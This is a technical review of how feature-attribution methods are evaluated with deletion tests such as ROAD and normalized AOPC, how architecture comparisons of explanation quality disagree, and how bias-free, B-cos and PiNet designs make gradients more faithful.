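Their own test, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes deleted pixels hard to detect by filling each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours plus a little noise. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill colour and 0.61 with ROAD's filling. Retraining also made little difference to the rankings once the deletions were hard to detect, so ROAD omits it. This cut the time to evaluate IG from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

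ROAD is still in use. Kim and colleagues used it to check Spectral IG, which again ranked first on all three of their networks.

### Replacement values and patch shapes

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred canvas for insertion because an oval region restored onto a plain canvas can look like a balloon. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained. Practice still varies. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses the dataset's average colour for both tests, while *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) repeats its evaluation with two kinds of replacement.

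*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharper maps do better on the deletion test and more spread-out maps do better on the insertion test. It also notes that deletion starts at the original photograph, while insertion starts far from it.

The shape of the deleted area can greatly affect accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, deleted half of every photograph in a dataset of birds without using any attributions. After retraining, accuracy was 71% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed a single random rectangle. A map that highlights compact areas therefore has an advantage over a speckled one.

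Song and colleagues also blurred finished attribution maps, which cannot add information about the network. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. The improvement alone doesn't prove that the tests are biased, because averaging out noise can bring a ranking closer to the truth. The random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contain no information about the network.

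### One ranking, two scores

These faults complicate comparisons of attribution methods even on a single network. Comparing networks is harder because a deletion score also depends on how each network's output responds to missing features.

Take two boat classifiers and a photograph in which all three features equal 1:

A = 0.5·hull + 0.2·sail + 0.1·water
B = 0.4 + 0.25·hull + 0.1·sail + 0.05·water

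Gradient×input ranks the features identically for both, and each attribution is exactly the drop that deleting the feature causes.

| Deleted | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Hull | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Hull and sail | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Everything | 0 | 0.40 |
| **AOPC** | **0.67** | **0.33** |

Both explanations are perfect, but A scores twice as high as B, because B still returns 0.4 when nothing is left.

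Real models have such default outputs. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, studied a model that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and predicts "no attack" even for an empty text. For comments without attacks, an explanation that highlights nothing therefore looks almost perfectly sufficient. They propose dividing comprehensiveness by the "null difference" (the output for the full input minus the output for an empty one). Dividing the AOPC in the same way gives 0.83 for both A and B. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) similarly rescales whole deletion curves between their two endpoints.

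This correction needs only one extra run of the model, but it adjusts only for the endpoints. Edin and colleagues compare f₁ with f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄, whose output also goes from 1 to 0. The correct ranking scores 0.75 on f₁ and 0.90 on f₂, simply because f₂ depends mostly on one feature. They also searched all possible orders of deletion for two models in which features interact:

| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
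|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The best possible ranking for the "or" model gets a lower AOPC than the worst possible ranking for the "and" model. A network with many redundant features resembles the "or" model, so it would tend to score low however good its explanations were.

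### Normalized AOPC

Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The equation printed in the paper subtracts the highest score in the numerator, but the paper's algorithm subtracts the lowest, which is clearly the intended version. With the algorithm's version, the best ranking scores 1 and the worst scores 0. A ranking that wrongly puts the sail ahead of the hull scores 0.625 on both classifier A and classifier B.

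Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of deletion, which is practical only for very short texts. For longer texts, a beam search approximates the limits by building up orders one word at a time and keeping only the most promising. With BERT, this took about a minute for a text with 100 features and ten minutes for one with 512 tokens. Models trained on the AG-News dataset needed a beam 200 times as wide as the others.

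They tested eight attribution methods on twelve text classifiers built on BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On short Yelp reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. The table compares rankings before and after normalization using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

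| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalization usually changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the methods, but the size of the change varied widely. The ranking of models by comprehensiveness barely changed on IMDB and changed almost completely on AG-News. Normalization cannot reorder the methods for a single input, because they all share the same limits, but it can reorder their average scores, because the limits differ between inputs.

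Edin and colleagues found eleven published studies that compared AOPC across models. Their results are a good reason to recheck those studies but do not show that the studies' conclusions were wrong.

Some differences between models remained after normalization. On long Yelp reviews, the best attribution method scored 0.75 with a BERT model and 0.44 with a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model fits the assumptions of current attribution methods less well, but they did not test this.

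Even normalized scores are not fully comparable, because the score of a random ranking differs between models. The average score over all deletion orders is 0.5 on f₁ and f₂, 0.33 on the "or" model and 0.67 on the "and" model. A normalized score of 0.6 is therefore better than chance on the first three models and worse than chance on the last. Reporting the score of a random ranking for each model would show this difference. The limits used for normalization also come from masked texts, so the search may find an order that lowers the output by creating a strange text instead of by removing evidence.

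### Controlling how much text remains

Attribution methods are also hard to compare when one leaves more of the input intact than another. Some tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that these tests keep more words for methods with larger scores. On film reviews with Llama-3.1 8B, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients (IG). Random scores also got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 compared with 0.089 for IG (higher is better in this version of the metric).

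Huang and Chan solve this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that the average score equals a target π. For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.09 average 0.45. To reach a target of 0.6, α must be ½, which changes the scores to 0.9 and 0.3. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the words. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95.

With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both Llama and Mistral. However, most methods beat random scores only at targets above 0.5, and on each model two or three of the eight methods still did worse than random on comprehensiveness.

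*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the same principle to explanations of different types, such as single tokens and longer spans. It deletes the same number of tokens for each type and for a random baseline.

Fixing the share of retained words does not make models comparable, because one model may need three words and another thirty. Huang and Chan also divide scores by the effect of an empty input, which can inflate them when that effect is small. On the question-answering dataset BoolQ, comprehensiveness averaged more than 2 for several methods on one model, while no score on the other four datasets exceeded 0.82. Their attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average on that model, at 0.92 compared with 0.77 for raw attention. Without BoolQ, its average falls slightly below that of raw attention, at 0.55 compared with 0.57.

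### What a raw deletion score can support

Within one network, a raw deletion score can support the claim that deleting one method's top-ranked features changes the output more than deleting another's. The claim holds only for the replacement value and patch size used. It is stronger if the methods keep the same order with a second replacement value, and if the better method also beats random patches of the same shape. It does not cover the sizes of the attributions, because the test uses only their ranking.

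A raw score cannot show that one architecture is easier to explain than another, or that a new training method has made explanations more faithful. Edin and colleagues warn that the same problem affects comparisons between networks that differ only in their random seed. It also affects the deletion tests that compared BCE probes with cross-entropy probes, since each probe makes a different model.

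The same problem arises when AOPC is used to judge networks themselves, as *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* proposed early on. AOPC tracked accuracy while a network trained on CIFAR-10, which could mean that its heatmaps were improving. But as a network grows more confident, its output starts higher and can fall further when parts of the image are deleted, so its AOPC could rise even if its heatmaps stayed equally good. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to report, at each stage of training, the output on intact and fully deleted images and the score of a random ranking, along with the best and worst possible scores where searching for them is feasible.

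## What comparisons across architectures have found

Raw deletion scores are not a fair way to compare networks, because they depend on how strongly each network's output reacts to missing features. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, proposed a score without this problem and used it to compare 23 attribution methods and a range of network designs on ImageNet. Among standard networks, the simpler designs scored better. Some results from 2026 favour more modern networks, but they use different measures and explanation methods.

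### The in-domain single-deletion score

For each image, the test has four steps:

1. Divide the image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches.
2. Replace one patch with the average colour, record how far the logit of the target class falls, and restore the patch. Do the same for the other 15.
3. Add up the attributions inside each patch.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the 16 sums and the 16 drops.

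The score is the average correlation over the ImageNet validation set. It is 1 if the map always ranks the patches in the right order and about 0 if the map's ranking is unrelated to the right order.

Scores that use only the order of the features can be compared across networks. The perfect explanations for the boat classifiers A and B had AOPC scores of 0.67 and 0.33. Deleting the hull, sail and water one at a time lowers A's output by 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and B's by 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05. The order is the same, so both explanations score 1 when only the order counts.

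A network might react to a blank patch simply because it has never seen one. Hesse and colleagues therefore fine-tune each network for 30 epochs with one random patch blanked in half of the training images, so that whole images and images with one blank patch appear in the same proportions in training and in the test. Because the patches are random, their position carries no information about the class and one fine-tuned network can be used for every attribution method, neither of which is true of ROAR.

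Fine-tuning makes the network being explained slightly different from the original. It changed ResNet-50's probability for the target class by 0.049 on average, while the average difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 was 0.133. It also changed which method performed better. Grad-CAM scored 0.342 and the best version of IG 0.261 without fine-tuning, compared with 0.236 and 0.255 with it.

Testing one patch at a time has a cost too, because it misses redundancy. Suppose a car detector computes

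S = min(1, wheel₁ + wheel₂) + 0.3 · plate

and all three features have the value 1.

| | First wheel | Second wheel | Number plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop when deleted alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| IG | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible score, even though deleting both wheels would lower the output by 1. A network with many backups can therefore score badly even when its maps are sensible. Hesse and colleagues accept this limit because, in their view, any usable explanation has to simplify the network.

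### Scores on one network

On ResNet-50, even the best method that works with any network scored only about 0.25. That was IG with a baseline of random noise.

| Method on ResNet-50 | Signed map | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| IG, random-noise baseline | 0.255 | 0.125 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | |
| IG, zero baseline | 0.196 | 0.111 |
| RISE | 0.131 | |
| Gradient×input | 0.070 | 0.103 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.073 |

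Discarding the signs roughly halved the scores of the better IG maps. In ordinary deletion tests, which remove more and more of the image, absolute values scored better. Signed maps did better again when Hesse and colleagues recomputed the map after every deletion. They suggest that signs matter more for small changes to an image and magnitudes for large ones.

Two networks designed to be explainable did better. A B-cos version of ResNet-50 scored 0.314, and BagNet-33 scored 0.797. BagNet-33 classifies regions of 33 × 33 pixels separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch affects only the regions that overlap it. The single-deletion score is higher when patches contribute separately, which helps explain BagNet-33's very large lead.

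### Depth, width and normalization

The next table shows how changes to ResNet-50 affected the scores of most attribution methods. The last column gives the accuracy when each image is missing its most damaging patch. All accuracies were measured after fine-tuning.

| Network | Attribution score compared with ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Accuracy without the most damaging patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | | 76.9% | 54.0% |
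| VGG-16 | Higher | 72.1% | 46.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | Lower | 82.7% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Higher | 70.6% | 43.4% |
| ResNet-101 | Lower | 77.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Lower still | 78.8% | 57.5% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | Lower | 78.5% | 57.7% |
| ResNet-50 without batch normalization | Higher | 75.1% | 49.3% |
| The same, also without biases | Higher still | 73.3% | 48.1% |

The effects of depth, batch normalization and biases were the same in a second family of networks, based on VGG.

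Removing biases should help in theory, because gradient×input is complete in ReLU networks without them. The benefit of removing batch normalization was a new finding, and Hesse and colleagues leave open whether it comes from removing the normalization itself or the biases that these layers also contain. Shattered gradients could explain the effect of depth, but the study did not measure gradient noise.

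Explaining the probability instead of the logit lowered the score of almost every method. This may be partly because the score is defined by drops in the logit. For the same reason, a map can score higher by highlighting a component that all the logits share, such as the 5·sky added to the boat and car logits.

### A trade-off with accuracy?

Hesse and colleagues conclude that accuracy and attribution quality trade off against each other. In the table above, every change that raised the attribution score lowered accuracy, and every change that raised accuracy lowered the score. Relative to the accuracy gained, adding depth lowered the score more than adding width did. The trade-off is not strict, since the B-cos network scored 0.06 higher on attribution than the best result on the ordinary ResNet-50 and was only about one point less accurate.

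The last column of the table shows that ResNet-50 loses 23 points of accuracy when the most damaging patch is missing. All the networks that scored lower than ResNet-50 lose less, down to 18 points for ViT-B/16, and those that scored higher lose more, such as 27 points for ResNet-18. The networks with low scores therefore depend less on any single patch. If they can use other patches when one is missing, as in the example of the two wheels, their scores could be lower without their maps being worse.

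BagNet-33 is an exception, losing only 13 points but having by far the highest score. A network can therefore depend little on single patches and still score high. Repeating the comparison with pairs and larger groups of patches would show whether the order of the networks holds. The study's checks with other fill values and grid sizes covered only the order of the methods on ResNet-50.

### Do method rankings carry over to transformers?

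Much of the evidence on attribution methods comes from convolutional networks, and it is useful for transformers only if the methods rank similarly there. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) runs the 4 × 4 test on ResNet-50, VGG-16 and ViT-B/16 but averages each method's scores over the three networks, which would hide any difference in ranking between them.

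*Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (Alber, 2019) compared explanations of several networks on one photograph of a baseball. The same method produced maps of very different quality for different networks, and the methods disagreed more on the more complex networks. But Hesse and colleagues, who used far more images, found that the ranking of methods was fairly stable across their three architectures.

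*Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark from August 2026, reaches the opposite conclusion. It tests 13 explanation methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 images. It ranks the methods on each network by how often the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the object's bounding box. The rank correlation between networks averaged only 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.48. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses linear attention, a formula that avoids the softmax and needs less computation.

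This test distinguishes poorly between methods because the bounding boxes are so large. A random point lands inside one 61% of the time, and eight of the eleven methods that apply to ResNet-50 score at least 0.92. For six methods, the researchers therefore also measured the share of attribution inside the object's exact outline. In the table below, VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

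| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, box | 0.98 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM, outline | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| VarGrad, box | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| VarGrad, outline | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Plain gradient, box | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Plain gradient, outline | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

An attribution map spread evenly over the image would score 0.18 on the outline measure. Grad-CAM gets a perfect box score on Swin-B even though about half of its attribution lies off the object.

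Scoring by outline instead of by box also changes how well method rankings appear to carry over from ResNet-50 to transformers. By outline, the ranking of the six methods on ResNet-50 correlates at 0.82 to 0.97 with their ranking on each of the five transformers other than EfficientViT, but at about −0.1 with their ranking on the two EfficientViT models. For ViT-B/16, the correlation is 0.82 by outline but only 0.56 by box. Six methods are not many, but the result agrees with the stable ranking that Hesse and colleagues found. Much of the apparent failure to carry over seems to come from the less precise box test and from the EfficientViT family.

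On EfficientViT, Grad-CAM's attribution scatters into the corners and background. The researchers found that the strength of the final features varied much less across the image than in Swin-B, which fits their explanation that linear attention spreads information everywhere. But they measured this on only 20 images and did not swap the attention type within one network. They acknowledge that the benchmark cannot separate the effects of architecture and size, because its eight networks range from about 9 to 88 million parameters.

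Localization does not measure whether a map is faithful, and the benchmark's faithfulness correlation was uninformative. Its averages all lie between −0.07 and 0.09, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant. The settings may explain this, since each trial changed only 224 of about 50,000 pixels and repeated this 20 times. The researchers also took absolute values of every map first, which discards the signs that made a large difference in Hesse and colleagues' test.

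Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each location by a ratio of higher derivatives, was much less robust on ViT-B/16 than on ResNet-50, with an average max-sensitivity of 17.2 compared with 0.19. The researchers attribute this to the ratio's denominator, which can come close to zero when attention connects all the tokens. In a rerun on 100 images, the ViT's average was 18.1 but its median was only 2.0, so a few extreme images account for most of the average. The rerun used a different implementation, which alone changed the result for ordinary Grad-CAM on the same ViT from 1.94 to 0.27.

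### Wafers and product photographs

Comparisons often use a different explanation method for each architecture, which makes it hard to know whether the architecture or the method caused a difference. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) also varied the method in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, but they added controls that separate the two effects. They trained four networks to recognize defect patterns on semiconductor wafers from 64 × 64 images, and explained the vision transformer with Attention Rollout and the other three with Grad-CAM.

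The table gives the area under the deletion curve for one training run per network. Lower values are better. The first three columns show results with deleted pixels replaced by zeros.

| Network and its method | Its method | Random order | RISE | Its method, blurred fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Rollout | 0.221 | 0.480 | 0.093 | 0.693 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.475 | 0.096 | 0.700 |
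| ResNet-18 with attention modules, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.091 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.130 | 0.681 |

The vision transformer has by far the best score in the first column, although it was the least accurate of the four networks. The gap remained when Jia and colleagues kept only images that all four classified correctly. Random orders gave similar scores on all four, so the gap did not arise simply because the networks react differently to missing pixels.

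The differences between networks came from the explanation method. Grad-CAM scored 0.492 on the same vision transformer, about as bad as a random order. When the researchers used RISE on every network, the differences nearly vanished. The results therefore give no reason to think the transformer itself is easier to explain.

Jia and colleagues argue that an explanation method works better the more directly it uses the operations behind the network's decision, as Rollout does with attention. But RISE, which uses none of these operations, beat every other method on the wafers. They therefore treat their principle as a guide to which method suits which network, and don't claim that methods using these operations are best.

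Low map resolution probably contributed as well. Swin-Tiny's last feature map has only 2 × 2 cells here, so Grad-CAM can do little more than rank the four quarters of the wafer. But Grad-CAM also failed on the transformer, whose patches form a 16 × 16 grid, so low resolution cannot be the only cause.

The ranking also depends on what replaces the deleted pixels. Replacing them with blurred pixels put the transformer close to last. On wafers, zero represents the empty background, so a zero fill removes a defect completely, while blurring may leave enough of it to recognize. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared more than 15 methods on natural images using a ResNet-50 and also found that the fill strongly affected their deletion ranking.

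The order also differed on a second dataset, photographs of industrial products with and without defects. With pretrained networks, ResNet-18 scored 0.413 and the transformer with Rollout scored 0.770, the worst of the four, yet the transformer's maps overlapped most with the defects. Jia and colleagues trained each network only once and used a different task, so they cannot say what caused the reversal. Some of these networks might classify a blacked-out product as defective, which would keep their scores high even if the map was good.

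### Explanations during training

More accurate networks usually differ in other ways too, so comparing finished networks cannot isolate the effect of accuracy on explanations. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026) followed networks during training in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*. They trained VGG16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny from scratch on ten subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each. For three of these subsets, they analysed ten saved versions of each network, with accuracies from about 10% to 80%, for 90 models in total.

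They explained these models with Grad-CAM and CRAFT. CRAFT breaks a late layer's activations into recurring patterns, called concepts, and scores each one's importance.

| Measure | As accuracy rose | Comparison of architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation, both methods | No consistent trend | |
| Effect of deleting top concepts, CRAFT | Rose for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, flat for VGG16 | VGG16 worst |
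| Similarity of explanations after randomizing weights, CRAFT | Rose (worse) for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt | ConvNeXt best on average |
| Sensitivity to small image changes, Grad-CAM | Rose (worse), mostly for VGG16 and ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt best, VGG16 worst |
| Sensitivity to small image changes, CRAFT | Rose (worse) clearly only for ConvNeXt | VGG16 best, ConvNeXt worst at high accuracy |
| Sparseness, Grad-CAM | Rose, mostly for VGG16 | VGG16 sparsest |

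The paper's abstract lists lower sensitivity as a benefit of further training for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, but these measurements show no such fall.

Only the second row suggests that explanations became more faithful, but growing confidence could also raise that score, as it can raise AOPC during training. The sensitivity results do not clearly show a decline in quality either, because a network that has learned little may produce much the same map for every image, and such a map is very stable.

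Training thus improved some measures and worsened others, which does not support a general trade-off between accuracy and explanation quality. The pattern that Hesse and colleagues found could still hold, because Göller and colleagues did not use the single-deletion score.

### Why the studies disagree

VGG-16 does better than ResNet-50 in one study but has the less faithful explanations in another. Both results can be correct because the studies used different measures.

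| | AOPC | Rank correlation with single deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A, wrong order | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Classifier B, correct order | 0.33 | 1 |

Network A has the better raw deletion score because its output reacts more strongly, but B does better on rank correlation because its map is right. Rank correlation is the better guide to which network has the more accurate explanations, provided that the difference between the networks isn't due to redundancy.

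The explanation method can also reverse the networks' order. Among Göller and colleagues' networks, VGG16 was the least stable with Grad-CAM and the most stable with CRAFT.

Some of the differences between Grad-CAM maps may come from their resolution. On the 512 × 512 images in that study, the last convolutional layer of a standard VGG16 has 32 × 32 cells, compared with 16 × 16 in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. A single cell therefore covers about 0.1% of the image in VGG16 and 0.4% in the other two, so VGG16's maps can be sparser. Resolution is less likely to explain VGG16's lead in Hesse and colleagues' test, because it led with most methods, including ones that score individual pixels.

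Fine-tuning may also contribute to the disagreement. It reversed the ranking of Grad-CAM and IG on ResNet-50, and it might affect some architectures more than others. Hesse and colleagues compared the architectures only after fine-tuning, so their results do not show whether it does.

Few of the comparisons change one factor at a time. VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ in depth, layer types, normalization and accuracy. Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 changes the design of the blocks as well as their number. Removing batch normalization also requires initializing the network differently. The comparisons of ResNet-50 with its 101- and 152-layer versions come closer to isolating one factor, as does the comparison with its wider version. In both cases, the larger networks' maps agreed less well with the effects of deleting single patches.

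Jia and colleagues tested two explanation methods on the same vision transformer, so differences between networks could not affect the comparison. Switching from Rollout to Grad-CAM raised the deletion score from 0.22 to 0.49, nearly as much as the largest difference they found between architectures. Researchers who use a different explanation method for each architecture can therefore easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between networks.

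## Building and training networks for more faithful gradients

Most remedies for poor attributions change the explanation method. Designers can also change the network, either by restricting its layers or training it so that its gradients are less erratic. These changes usually reduce accuracy somewhat or require more computation, and each corrects only some of the distortions.

### Networks without biases

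Gradient×input needs a single gradient but is often incomplete, while IG is complete but needs many gradients. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, proved that the two methods coincide when a ReLU network has no bias terms and IG starts from zero. Write ∂ᵢS for the derivative of the logit with respect to input i:

1. Without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies the output of every layer by α, so S(αx) = αS(x).
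2. Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives α · ∂ᵢS(αx) = α · ∂ᵢS(x). The gradient at αx therefore equals the gradient at x.
3. IG averages the gradient over the points αx between zero and the input. These gradients are all equal, so IGᵢ = xᵢ · ∂ᵢS(x), which is gradient×input.

If S(αx) = αᵏS(x) for some k ≥ 1, the same argument shows that IG equals gradient×input divided by k. For a product of two bias-free networks, k is 2, so IG is half of gradient×input, which removes the double counting.

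Convolutions, max-pooling and average-pooling all satisfy the first step. Softmax attention, LayerNorm and GELU do not, so the result does not cover standard transformers.

Removing biases addresses incompleteness and one form of saturation. The logit of a bias-free network changes at a constant rate as a black image brightens into the photograph, so it doesn't plateau along IG's path. The wheel detector min(1, x₁ + x₂) levels off only because of the constant 1. Gradients can still be noisy, since max(x₁, x₂) needs no bias and its gradient jumps when the other input becomes the larger one.

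Accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly. A prediction counts as correct for top-5 accuracy if the right class has one of the five highest logits.

| | AlexNet | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 accuracy, with biases | 79.21% | 90.44% | 92.56% |
| Top-5 accuracy, without biases | 78.54% | 90.25% | 91.12% |
| Difference between gradient×input and IG, with biases | 79.0% | 97.8% | 93.8% |
| Difference between gradient×input and IG, without biases | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

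The main benefit of removing biases is speed. In tests that blur pixels in order of importance, gradient×input on the bias-free AlexNet did as well as IG, which used 128 gradient computations. The tests don't show that IG itself improves without biases. When the least important pixels were blurred first, the average logit was 7.38 on the bias-free network and 7.57 on the ordinary one, although raw scores from two networks are hard to compare.

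Speed matters most when training uses attributions. An attribution prior is a loss term that penalizes unwanted attributions, such as those on the background, so it needs a new attribution map at every training step. Hesse and colleagues compared their method with Expected Gradients, which estimates IG from randomly chosen reference inputs. On a small health-survey task, Expected Gradients needed about 32 reference inputs to match the bias-free network. Training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with that many reference inputs would take about 130 times as long.

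The proof also uses a fixed baseline of zero. A bias-free network gives a black image a logit of zero for every class, and black pixels get no attribution, as with IG from a black baseline.

### B-cos networks

An ordinary neuron computes w·x = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between its weights and its input. Large weights can therefore produce a large output even when the input matches them poorly. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, fix the length of the weights at 1 and raise the cosine to a power B:

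B-cos(x; w) = ‖x‖ · |cos θ|ᴮ · sign(cos θ)

The output cannot exceed ‖x‖, and it equals ‖x‖ only when the weights point in the same direction as the input. The table shows three neurons that receive the input (3, 4), which has length 5.

| Weights | cos θ | Ordinary output | B-cos output, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

For a given input, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose rows are the weights scaled by |cos θ|ᴮ⁻¹. The product of these matrices, W(x), represents the whole network for that input, so the logits are exactly W(x)x. Multiplying each entry in a class's row of W(x) by the matching input value gives contributions that add up to the class's logit.

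For a given image, a ReLU network without biases also reduces to a single matrix, but the rows of that matrix usually look like noise. B-cos training makes the rows look like the objects they detect. The binary cross-entropy loss rewards a high logit for the correct class, and because every neuron's output is capped, the network can reach a high logit only by aligning its weights with patterns typical of that class. Böhle and colleagues also give each pixel six colour channels (r, g, b, 1−r, 1−g and 1−b), so that a black pixel is not all zeros and can contribute to the output.

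The design addresses incompleteness and noise, but W(x) treats the cosine as a constant, much as some transformer methods freeze attention weights, so it omits any influence that acts through the cosine. For the neuron with weights (1, 0), the contributions are 1.8 from the first input and 0 from the second. Yet setting the second input to zero would raise the output from 1.8 to 3, because the remaining input would align perfectly with the weights. Gradient×input gives 2.95 for the first input and −1.15 for the second. The second value is nearly right, but the first is too high, since removing the first input lowers the output by 1.8.

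Converting four ImageNet networks changed their accuracy by anywhere from a gain of 0.6 points (VGG-11) to a loss of 1.9 points (Inception-v3). Training and inference took up to 60% longer than for ordinary networks of the same size. Raising B improved localization but eventually lowered accuracy, from 93.8% at B = 1.25 to 92.4% at B = 2.5 on CIFAR-10.

In the grid pointing game, the built-in B-cos explanations scored close to the maximum, and no post hoc method did as well on the conventional networks. The alignment may not fully explain this advantage, because the B-cos networks were also trained with binary cross-entropy, which greatly improved LRP's localization in Gairola and colleagues' probes even without B-cos layers. On the single-deletion test, a B-cos ResNet-50 had a modest lead.

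### PiNets

Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that the linear form of a B-cos network appears only after someone collapses all its layers. They want the network to compute the explanation first and then build the prediction from it in one simple step. Their pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets, compute

y = a + Σᵢ πᵢ(x) · zᵢ

Here z contains features that people can interpret, such as the pixels. An encoder extracts information from the image, and a decoder turns it into one coefficient πᵢ per pixel. The last layer multiplies each pixel by its coefficient and adds up the products, so the products always sum to the prediction apart from the constant a.

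This guarantees completeness but not a useful map. In one experiment, PiNets classified images of simple shapes by whether they contained a triangle. A version with a poorly designed decoder was very accurate, but its maps looked random. The encoder had already computed the answer, and the decoder could pass it on through any pixels.

A decoder built from transposed convolutions, which enlarge feature maps while preserving their layout, produced maps that highlighted the triangles. After Lobet and Chiaromonte tuned a cut-off for each method, these maps were somewhat worse than Grad-CAM's. They became comparable when Lobet and Chiaromonte either averaged ten networks or added a penalty on how much the map changes when the network is given the image multiplied by that map.

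A second test used satellite images of floods. A PiNet was trained only on how many pixels in each image were water, dry land or unusable. Its map still scored 0.256 for overlap with the true water, compared with 0.332 for a network trained on pixel-by-pixel labels. PiNets need both an encoder and a decoder, which adds computation. It is unknown whether they would be less accurate on a benchmark such as ImageNet, because the classification test used only toy shapes and kept only networks with at least 98% validation accuracy.

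### Why adversarial training cleans up gradients

Adversarial training teaches a network to correctly classify images that have been altered to raise its loss as much as possible, with each pixel changed by at most a small limit ε. Its purpose is to make the network resist attacks, but it also tends to produce gradient maps that look more like the object in the image.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on the data manifold, the small part of pixel space that realistic images occupy. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are equal in every photograph, and the network should output 2 when both are 1. Any S = ax₁ + bx₂ with a + b = 2 fits the data perfectly, including one with the gradient (11, −9). This gradient splits into two perpendicular parts:

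(11, −9) = (1, 1) + (10, −10)

The first part describes changes that keep the pixels equal and so produce another realistic image. The second part, which makes up most of the map, describes changes that never occur in the data. It also makes the network fragile, since raising the first pixel by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 increases the output by 2.

A penalty on the squared length of the gradient removes the part that points off the data manifold without affecting any prediction on real images. Shrinking the part that lies along the manifold would make the predictions worse, so moderate training for robustness mostly preserves it. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, for very small random noise, a network is insensitive to off-manifold changes exactly when its gradients lie along the manifold. They did not prove that robust training always produces such networks.

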